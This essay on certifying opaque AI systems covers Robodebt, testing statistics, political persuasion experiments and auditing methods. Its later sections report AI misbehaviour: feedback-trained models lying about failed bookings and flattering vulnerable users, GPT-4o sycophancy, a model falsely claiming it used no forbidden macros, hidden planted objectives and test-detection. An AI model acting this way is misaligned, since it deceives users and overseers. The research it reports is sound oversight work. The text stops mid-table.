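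Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when he correctly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. This hypothetical benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 in a fortnight. Averaging his income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by A$450. Over the 13 fortnights he claimed, this produces a debt of A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

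The early letters did not make the averaging clear, and people often had to find payslips from years before to prove the figure wrong. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

Anyone who knew the scheme's rule for averaging income could have found the fault by hand. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this averaging would not comply with the law. But nobody had told the rule to the people who received the letters, so they were no more able to check the decisions than customers of a bank that uses a neural network.

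Robodebt would also have passed a good deal of technical inspection. Tan distinguishes between showing that a product meets its formal specification and showing that the specification captures what people need. An inspector could have traced every line of a Robodebt program to a requirement to average incomes and passed the program, even though that requirement was unlawful. Kroll wants to know the reasons behind a design because tracing, though a strong check on programmers, is a weak check on whoever decides what the program is for.

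### When the rules outgrow their keepers

Even the people who maintain written rules can lose track of them. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts a customer's order needed and how they fitted together. XCON started with about 750 rules in 1980 and had about 6,200 by 1987, when Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that about half of them changed every year. Each rule was readable, but its effect depended on which others had already applied, so a maintainer who changed one might not foresee how an order would be affected. Digital had to develop a new method, RIME, to reorganise the whole collection.

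*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, says that logical systems are usually easier to understand than statistical ones. But it is unclear whether this would still be true of a logical system with 100,000 rules compared with a statistical model with 100,000 nodes. Mathematical proof can help with large programs, but it takes so much work that developers seldom apply it to a whole program. In the CICS project, a well-known example that MIRI cites, developers applied formal methods to only about a tenth of the system.

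XCON is good evidence that a system can become hard to understand even when its rules are written down. Its maintainers were still better off than the developers of a large neural network. When XCON got an order wrong, they could find the rules that had applied and change one. When a network misclassifies a photograph, its developers can retrain it or filter its output, but they usually cannot identify the part that caused the error.

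### What passing a test proves

Experts who cannot learn much from reading a system have to rely mainly on testing it, and there is a simple limit on what testing alone can establish. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases. If the tests are independent of one another, the probability that it passes all n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n passes:

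p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than p, a run with no failures would have less than a 5% chance, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower.

| Tests, all passed | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

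The approximation is poor for only six tests, so the table gives the exact figure. By that figure, if the second bank had tried its threshold on six new borrowers and made no mistakes, it could still have been wrong about more than a third of its customers. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

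The formula depends on some demanding assumptions. The tests must be a fair sample of the cases the system will meet. Someone trying to get round a chatbot's safeguards looks for the rare inputs that work, so a low failure rate on ordinary questions offers little protection. The system must also stay the same, as Tan points out, so a bank that retrains its model has to start counting again. Someone must be able to recognise a failure, which is easy when a borrower defaults but hard when a chatbot gives subtly bad advice. Finally, the system must behave the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for a model that can detect when it is being tested.

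The arithmetic is the same for programmed systems. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion flying hours. To demonstrate that, a test rig would have to run without a failure for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, so engineers rely instead on what they can learn from the design and the code. The four spoiler tests are persuasive only because the inspector has also read the line of code they test. Four passes alone would be compatible with a failure rate of more than 50%.

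### Three hundred million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

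That is the shortest possible test, since it requires a perfect record. If the cars do kill people at about the rate human drivers do, measuring that rate to within 20% means testing until about 96 people have died. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root, and 1.96 times the square root of 96 is about a fifth of 96. At the human rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

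These figures assume that the test roads resemble the ones on which people will use the cars, that fatal crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, and that the manufacturer does not change the cars or their software during testing. The last assumption is particularly unrealistic, because manufacturers improve their software all the time. The number of years needed depends on the size of the fleet, and Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 100 million miles without a human driver by the middle of 2025. But it drove those miles on public roads, with passengers, so much of the evidence comes only after people are relying on the cars.

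More common harms are far easier to test for. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate of reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough, and their fleet could cover that in about two months. Loan models are easier still to test. If a model is wrong about one borrower in ten, a random sample of about 860 borrowers would be enough to estimate its error rate to within two percentage points. A certifier who can only run tests may therefore assess a loan model well but learn almost nothing about the risk of a disaster that a system causes once in a hundred million uses.

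### What experts lose

For users, programmed systems are mostly no easier to check than learned ones. The sub-postmasters and the Australians billed for invented debts knew no more about how the computer had reached its figure than a KKBOX listener knows about how her next song was chosen. Written rules helped them only after someone else obtained the rules or the records. The argument that users need an expert to check on their behalf therefore applies equally to accounting systems and neural networks. A law requiring such checks 25 years ago might have spared hundreds of sub-postmasters.

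Learned systems are harder for experts to check than programmed ones. A lawyer could condemn Robodebt after reading one sentence, and an aircraft inspector can rule out whole classes of failure by reading code. An expert can have complete access to the weights of a large learned model and still be unable to check it this way. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, says that the behaviour of such models may be difficult to describe fully by breaking requirements down, as engineers do for conventional systems. Learning from data therefore helps explain why certifiers have a harder job, though it is a poor explanation of why users need them.

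Engineers can recover some of what they lose by putting a programmed check around the learned part. In Tan's example, an AI system wrote a program for designing a section of an aircraft wing. The program had to pass 23 fixed checks before the engineers would use it, and it passed them all on the first attempt. Such checks work the same way whether a person or an AI system produced the design. A short, traceable program could also reject any "runway" that the network reports in the middle of a lake.

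A programmed check on a learned system's outputs works only if people can write down what a bad output looks like. They can for a wing or a runway, but it is hard to see how anyone could write such a rule for manipulative advice. The check on a chatbot would probably have to be another learned model, and two models that agree may be making the same mistake. Tan cites research that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, including large, accurate ones from different companies.

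## Whether opaque systems manipulate people on a large scale

Kokuryo and colleagues worried about black-box machines "manipulating human society", which involves changing what people believe or want. A loan model that refuses the wrong people harms them without doing this. News feeds and chatbots are more likely to manipulate people, and researchers have now run experiments on both, some with tens of thousands of people.

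### Three kinds of influence

The fear of large-scale manipulation covers three problems that need different remedies. One is deliberate manipulation by the people who operate a system. In the project behind *AI for Everyone*, Monroy and colleagues looked for ways to detect networks of automated Twitter accounts, which can make a topic trend or misrepresent a politician's opponents. The people who run such a network know what it is for, and Kokuryo and colleagues sensibly treat this kind of manipulation as unethical use, separately from the problem of black boxes.

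A system can also learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Training that rewards clicks or approval reinforces whatever produces them, which may include flattery and lies. This possibility best fits the fear of black boxes, because even the developer may not know what the system has learned.

The third is ordinary persuasion. A chatbot that gives a voter three sound reasons to support a policy has influenced her, but she can consider the reasons and reject them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers evidence for a person to scrutinise, from manipulation, which bypasses a person's judgement, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A single conversation can easily contain both persuasion and manipulation.

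Manipulation doesn't require a learned system. A programmer can write one line of code that makes a hotel website display "only two rooms left" regardless of how many rooms are vacant. The guest is deceived because she cannot see the bookings, so a simpler program would not help her.

### The definition in EU law

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright in paragraph 1(a) of *Article 5*. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator, the conditions are cumulative, so a system escapes the ban if it fails to meet any one of them. In outline, they are:

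1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. That decision causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

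The European Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts how the European Parliament's amendments led to broader wording. The original wording would have missed most of the ways a chatbot could manipulate people, since its users can read every word it writes.

The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. On that reading, the ban covers manipulation that a system learned by itself, although its word "purposefully" is a poor fit for a technique that nobody chose.

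The requirement of significant harm is hard to meet, and hard to assess before a system is released, because an examiner can observe how a chatbot talks to people but not the decisions they will later make. Partly for this reason, Akbulut and colleagues count the attempt to manipulate as a harm in itself. They also point out that harms too small to count as significant for one person may add up across a society.

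None of the five conditions depends on whether users understand how the system works, so a program's readability does not determine whether it complies with this law.

### How training can produce manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how a language model can learn to manipulate without anyone asking it to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

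1. The model talks to a large number of simulated users, played by another language model.
2. Each simulated user rates the conversation, much as a real user might click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. The researchers select the conversations with especially good and especially bad ratings.
4. Training makes replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely.

In one setting, the model acted as a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it. After a few rounds, the model began telling them it had booked their tickets or trying to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, it played a therapist to people who wanted to return to drugs, violence or theft, and learned to encourage them because they rated encouragement highly.

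Few real users would reward a therapist for harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2%. The model learned to give such encouragement to those users and proper advice to nearly everyone else. It distinguished them by cues in their background, such as a remark that a person was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot.

A calculation with invented figures shows why training leads to this result. Suppose 98% of users prefer candid advice and 2% prefer flattery. The table shows the proportion of conversations that get a thumbs-up.

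| What the model does | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone candid advice | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.692 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.214 |
| Flatters only the 2% | 0.70 | 0.90 | **0.704** |

Flattering everyone would sharply lower the model's ratings, but flattering only the people who like flattery produces the highest average, 0.012 above candour. Training can still produce this behaviour despite the small gain, provided that the model sometimes flatters by chance and can tell who likes flattery.

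The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to improve the model's behaviour as a therapist, even when they made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This stopped the model from lying in the booking task, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

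Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. The model's written reasoning was little help either, because it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

If 2% of users are vulnerable, an outside examiner needs only about 150 conversations with typical users to have a 95% chance of including at least one vulnerable person. But the test users must resemble the real ones, and someone must recognise the bad advice. Williams and colleagues think that only the model's developer can make this check, because it requires examples like those used in training. A developer could give those examples to an examiner, however, so their argument supports giving examiners access to training data.

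The experiment shows that training a model on approval can lead it to manipulate users, but it doesn't show that this happens often in commercial products. The users were simulated, and the researchers concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, though these too are small by current standards.

### Feeds that change moods and opinions

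Facebook ran an early and notorious test of influence through a feed in January 2012, when its researchers altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week without telling them. Some people saw fewer of their friends' posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

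The uproar was more about consent than the size of the effect. The experiment was opaque only because it was secret. The researchers sorted posts by checking them against a list of emotional words, a method anyone could have understood. An outsider who saw the plan could have objected before the experiment began.

Researchers later found ways to study feeds without a platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter, before the 2024 election. Their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, appeared in *Science* in 2025. A language model scored political posts for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party. After three days with no changes, the extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down the feed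 for some participants and added more such posts for others.

A week of seeing fewer hostile posts made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), while a week of seeing more made them feel 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with roughly three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while reading their feed, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey.

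When asked afterwards, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Most were therefore unaware of the influence, though nobody tested whether explaining it would have weakened it. Participants could see the posts themselves, and a hostile post can presumably make a reader angry even if she knows why it is at the top of her feed.

This experiment measured what reordering a feed can do, but it did not measure the effects of X's own algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied those effects in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on either X's algorithmic feed or a feed of posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

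Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. Those who switched also gave more priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and viewed Ukraine's president less favourably. Their attachment to a party and their hostility to the other side did not change.

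Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed after they switched the algorithm off. In their data, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on ended up following conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who did not.

The result is important but fairly fragile. It rests on about 1,200 people who had already chosen the chronological feed before the study. Most users had not, so they may respond differently. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, but the study was too small to compare groups reliably.

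These participants knew which feed they were using, so knowing that an algorithm had chosen the posts did not protect them. They probably did not know about the feed's political tilt. X had published the algorithm's source code a few months earlier, but researchers needed an experiment to measure its effect on opinions. The second bank's code also explained little without the records used to train its system.

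An examiner could have found the tilt in advance by running both feeds for the same accounts. When Gauthier and colleagues did this, conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3% and 26.7%. The change in users' opinions would have been much harder to predict, since measuring it took weeks and thousands of users. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest platforms, and because these take place after people have started using a feed, they could at least look for such changes.

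The study also does not establish whether anyone at X wanted this result. Earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. A feed that promotes whatever gets the most likes and comments could acquire a political slant without anyone intending it, but somebody could also adjust a feed to produce one. Users would see much the same posts either way. The system's opacity makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, even if it did not cause the effect.

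### Persuasion in conversation

Chatbots can move opinions further than feeds do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a group who had no such conversation.

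Talking with a model was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by a similar model. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

The methods that worked were less sinister than many people had feared. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point on average.

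This looks like ordinary persuasion, except that many of the facts were wrong. When instructed to use facts, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. Even so, people who hear a new claim about every 20 seconds cannot check them all, so they may reason from false ones.

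In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. According to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, talking to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues found shifts of about 10 points among opposition voters. Here too, the chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence.

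Facts and evidence accounted for most of the persuasion, so there is little reason to think that users would have resisted if they had understood neural networks. A related experiment, reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), supports this. Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans policy arguments written by AI. Nearly all of those told that an AI had written them believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how far they changed their minds. The label didn't explain how the AI works, but it is the kind of disclosure a law could realistically require.

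An examiner could measure a chatbot's persuasiveness before release by surveying people before and after a conversation with it, as both teams did. It is less clear how the result should affect certification, since few people would want to ban a chatbot for being good at persuading smokers to quit. Accuracy is a better thing to certify, because false claims are a fault whichever side they favour.

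Certification also does little to stop a determined operator. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. They had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. Anyone with modest resources could do the same with a certified model whose parameters are public, and would have no reason to ask for a new certificate.

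### A direct test of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tried to measure manipulation, not just persuasion. Their 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. A third read one-sided information cards. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of pushing them towards one option. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques with half of these people and not to deceive the rest.

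The techniques included appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of these in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. The 8.8% is more worrying because it suggests that a goal alone can lead a model to manipulate.

The table shows how many of the people who initially preferred the other option changed sides.

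| Subject | Information cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For policy and investment, both chatbots changed more minds than the cards did, but the difference between the chatbots was not statistically significant. Most of their influence therefore seems to have come from the conversation, not the manipulative techniques. Some techniques may have backfired, since people were less likely to change sides after appeals to fear or guilt. For supplements, however, only the chatbot told to manipulate did better than the cards.

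The participants did not know the model's instructions. People who discussed policy with the chatbot that had only a hidden goal rated it 3.7 out of 5 on average for being balanced and objective, although it was arguing for one side. The problem was again secrecy. The operator could have corrected that impression by telling them its goal in a sentence, and nobody would have needed to interpret the model's parameters.

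The study is also the best evidence that an examiner could test for manipulation before release. It required only conversations with the model, and Google had published some of the results when it launched Gemini 3. But results for one subject or country were a poor guide to the others, so a certificate based on tests with British voters might be of little use to Indian investors.

Examiners would also have to agree on what counts as manipulation. The researchers used a language model to find the manipulative replies, and it classified 95% of clear examples correctly. On difficult examples, it matched human judgements only 57% of the time. In a small sample, experts agreed only weakly with the model, and the experts' agreement with lay people was no better than chance.

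### Attachment and flattery

People who grow fond of a chatbot may be easier to influence, even when they know it is a machine. Danit Gal's study of Replika reviews found that people could form emotional attachments to the chatbot's invented personality, and that those who wanted artificial company found the chatbot most gratifying. Gal also found harm, but reviews cannot establish its cause, and people who post them are not typical users. The reviews do suggest that people became attached to Replika without being mistaken about what it was.

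De Freitas and colleagues found clearer signs of pressure in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They analysed 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps and found that roughly two in five prompted a manipulative reply, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with American adults, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many further messages, out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

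Users could see what these apps were doing, and in the experiments the more manipulative replies made people more inclined to give up the app. As with the feed on X, an outsider cannot tell whether a developer wrote the tactic into the app or training on engagement produced it. But an examiner can easily detect the tactic by saying goodbye a few hundred times and reading the replies. One of the apps, Flourish, did not use these tactics, so a companion app can evidently do without them.

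The closest real case to Williams and colleagues' experiment came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them excessively and praised obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The company later said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

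Before the release, the new version had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the tests that could hold up a release was specifically for flattery.

An outside examiner could probably have caught this, and an independent one might have given the testers' unease more weight. The flattery was so blatant that the public noticed it within days. A version that flattered only vulnerable people would have been much harder to spot, and the published tests for flattery might have missed it, as they did for Williams and colleagues. But an examiner could still have asked what the training rewarded. OpenAI's records would have contained the answer, which would have been a good reason to test for flattery before release.

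### Small effects and many people

Sceptics can fairly say that most of these effects are small or short-lived. Facebook's experiment changed about one in a thousand of the words users wrote, and the changes in mood on X had faded by the end of the study. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues reply that switching an algorithm off may not undo what it has already done. This is plausible, but some of the main evidence for it comes from their own study.

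Studies found the larger effects among paid participants who had agreed to a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled argument about politics with a chatbot. Voters also hear from the other side, which may cancel some of the effect.

The usual reply is that a small effect matters when it reaches enough people, though it is easy to overestimate how much. Kramer and colleagues made this argument themselves, correctly estimating that an effect as small as theirs would alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. Suppose that 10 million people vote and that 2 million of them use the same chatbot. If a tenth of those users discuss the election with it, and it changes the votes of 2% of those who do, it changes 4,000 votes. Each vote that moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two,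 so the margin would shift by 8,000 votes, or 0.08% of the total, which is enough to decide only a very close election.

The calculation also assumes that the chatbot always pushes users in the same direction. The effects of several chatbots with different leanings would partly cancel out, while those of a single dominant chatbot would not. The case for outside examination is therefore stronger for a system with hundreds of millions of users than for one of many small competitors, even if both have the same effect on each person.

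A small average can also hide severe harm to a small share of users. If a chatbot moves 2% of its users by 20 points and leaves the rest alone, the average shift is only 0.4 points, which most surveys would be too small to detect. For a product with 500 million users, 2% is 10 million people. An examiner who reports only the average would miss them, so it makes more sense to test separately with people who are lonely, ill or heavily dependent on the chatbot.

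## What experts can find out when they are given access

An examiner can look for some kinds of manipulation just by talking to a chatbot, but she needs the developer's records to find out what its training rewarded. What she can learn therefore depends on what the developer lets her see and how good her methods are. Researchers have begun to test such methods by planting faults in models and asking other people, or AI systems, to find them.

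### Levels of access

At the start of 2024, outside auditors of the leading models could generally do little more than query them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this was not enough. They distinguish black-box and white-box access from "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code and documents. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to interview staff. The table applies all four kinds of access to the second bank, whose threshold rose from 28,000 to 46,000 after a change to borrower D's record.

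| Access | What an examiner can test | At the second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Error rates, differences between groups, responses to tricks she thinks of | She can find the threshold by trying different incomes |
| Parameters and internal activity (white-box) | Weaknesses that an automated search finds, hidden abilities, some of what happens between input and output | She can read the figure 46,000 |
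| Training data and documents (outside-the-box) | Errors in the data, the quality of the developer's own tests | She can see that somebody changed D's record |
| Conversations with staff | The reasons for decisions, and facts that nobody wrote down | A clerk can tell her that the change was a typing error |

Queries work well when the examiner knows what she is looking for. She could find a threshold anywhere between 0 and 100,000, to the nearest unit, in 17 queries by halving the range each time. But if the model also refused everyone born on 29 February, she would probably never notice. A large model accepts too many inputs to try them all, so examiners have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues report that black-box tests have been unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test questions miss.

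An outside expert who can only query a chatbot cannot tell whether the model itself refuses a dangerous request or a separate filter blocks it. The difference would matter if someone stole the model and ran it without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions could also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access allows a more systematic search. The calculation that training uses to adjust the weights can also show how a slight change to the input would affect the output. An examiner can use this to work step by step towards a message that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. She can also briefly retrain a copy of the model, which may bring out a dangerous ability that the original has but does not display. Casper and colleagues point out that she can do all this through a system that does not let her download the weights.

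*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries provide direct evidence about the system, work on any kind of model and expose fewer secrets. The paper also describes the results as guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is reasonable for a loan model, which gives the same answer whoever is asking, but it is no longer safe to assume for frontier models, many of which can recognise a test and could behave differently during it.

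Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says in Krywko's article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit work that none of its members understands.

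### A model with a planted objective

The clearest test of how much access helps auditors is a game that Marks and colleagues introduced in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team deliberately trains a model to have a fault, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. In this case, the fault was a hidden objective to exploit the mistakes of reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training.

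Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the chatbot, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired this objective:

1. The model trained on documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, which listed 52 biases that all reward models share. One was a liking for chocolate in recipes. Another, more harmful, was a dislike of advising people to see a doctor.
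2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases when it talked to users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

Anyone who asks for an omelette recipe and gets one with chocolate in it can see something is wrong. But to win, an auditor has to discover that the chocolate, the missing medical advice and dozens of other oddities have the same cause.

Human research teams attempted the game first. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the documents about the invented paper. This supports the claim that querying a model is not enough, though the decisive evidence was in the data, not the weights.

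Such experiments are hard to repeat with people, because there are few qualified experts and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can repeat the game as often as researchers like. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first ideas. When another program combined the findings of many such agents, the success rate rose to 42%.

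That is lower than it may seem. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of even five attempts would succeed about half the time. Either the agents tended to fail in the same way, or it was hard to tell which of their reports was right. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so the results may overstate the agents' ability.

Two other agents had narrower jobs. One wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified, and 88% of its attempts produced a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read. These agents could save a certifier a lot of work, but a person would still have to judge their findings.

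### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a pattern of activity associated with Texas appeared before the model answered "Austin". To check that this pattern mattered, the researchers replaced it with one associated with California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the pattern mattered, because the experiment could easily have shown otherwise. But it took a lot of human effort to explain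 one answer to a simple question, and the researchers had to find the patterns in a substitute model they had trained to imitate the original.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a faster method that produces descriptions in ordinary English. It uses two modified copies of the model:

1. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
2. The other copy sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
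3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that help the second to get close.

They measure success as

share recovered = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

where each error is an average squared distance. If guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the reconstruction an error of 3, the share recovered would be 0.7. The actual figures were between 0.6 and 0.8, so between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation did not survive translation into English.

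The descriptions have helped to find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activity mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led researchers to suspect the training data. They found examples in which the user's message had been translated into English but the reply had not. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, though nothing in the model's output did.

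The method also helped in the game with the hidden objective. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents using it won between 12% and 15% of the time without seeing the training data, while agents with only other tools won less than 3% of the time. A certifier who cannot get the training data could therefore recover some of the same information from the model itself, but she would probably fail far more often than she succeeded.

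Agents did better with only the data from the first stage of training than with all of it. They seemed to assume that the fault came from the later stages, so they mostly searched the data from those stages when they had them, and missed the documents about the invented paper. Chiodo's warning about a million documents seems to apply to AI agents too.

The descriptions often contain invented details. For a couplet about a hungry rabbit, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, especially when they recurred over several words. Each version of the tool reads only one layer. In the game, a version that read a later layer picked up some of the model's individual biases but not the idea that connected them. The tool also takes too much computation to use on every word of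 a long conversation.

Šekrst and Geld raise the more fundamental objection that a description can be good enough for the second copy to reproduce an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does, just as a shelf mark locates a book without describing its plot. An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answers this. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, converted both versions back into activations and used the difference to alter the model's activity. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme to match. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments link the activity to the output, but not that they reveal a "belief".

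A certifier can treat a suspicious description as a lead without settling that question, and then check it in another way, as the researchers did when they looked for faulty training data. The greater danger, which Šekrst and Geld also mention, is that a regulator will take the absence of suspicious descriptions as proof that nothing is wrong with the system.

### How often examiners find planted faults

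A single game could be unusually easy or hard, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and further training had made it less likely to confess. An AI agent examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any guess was right, a generous standard.

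| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
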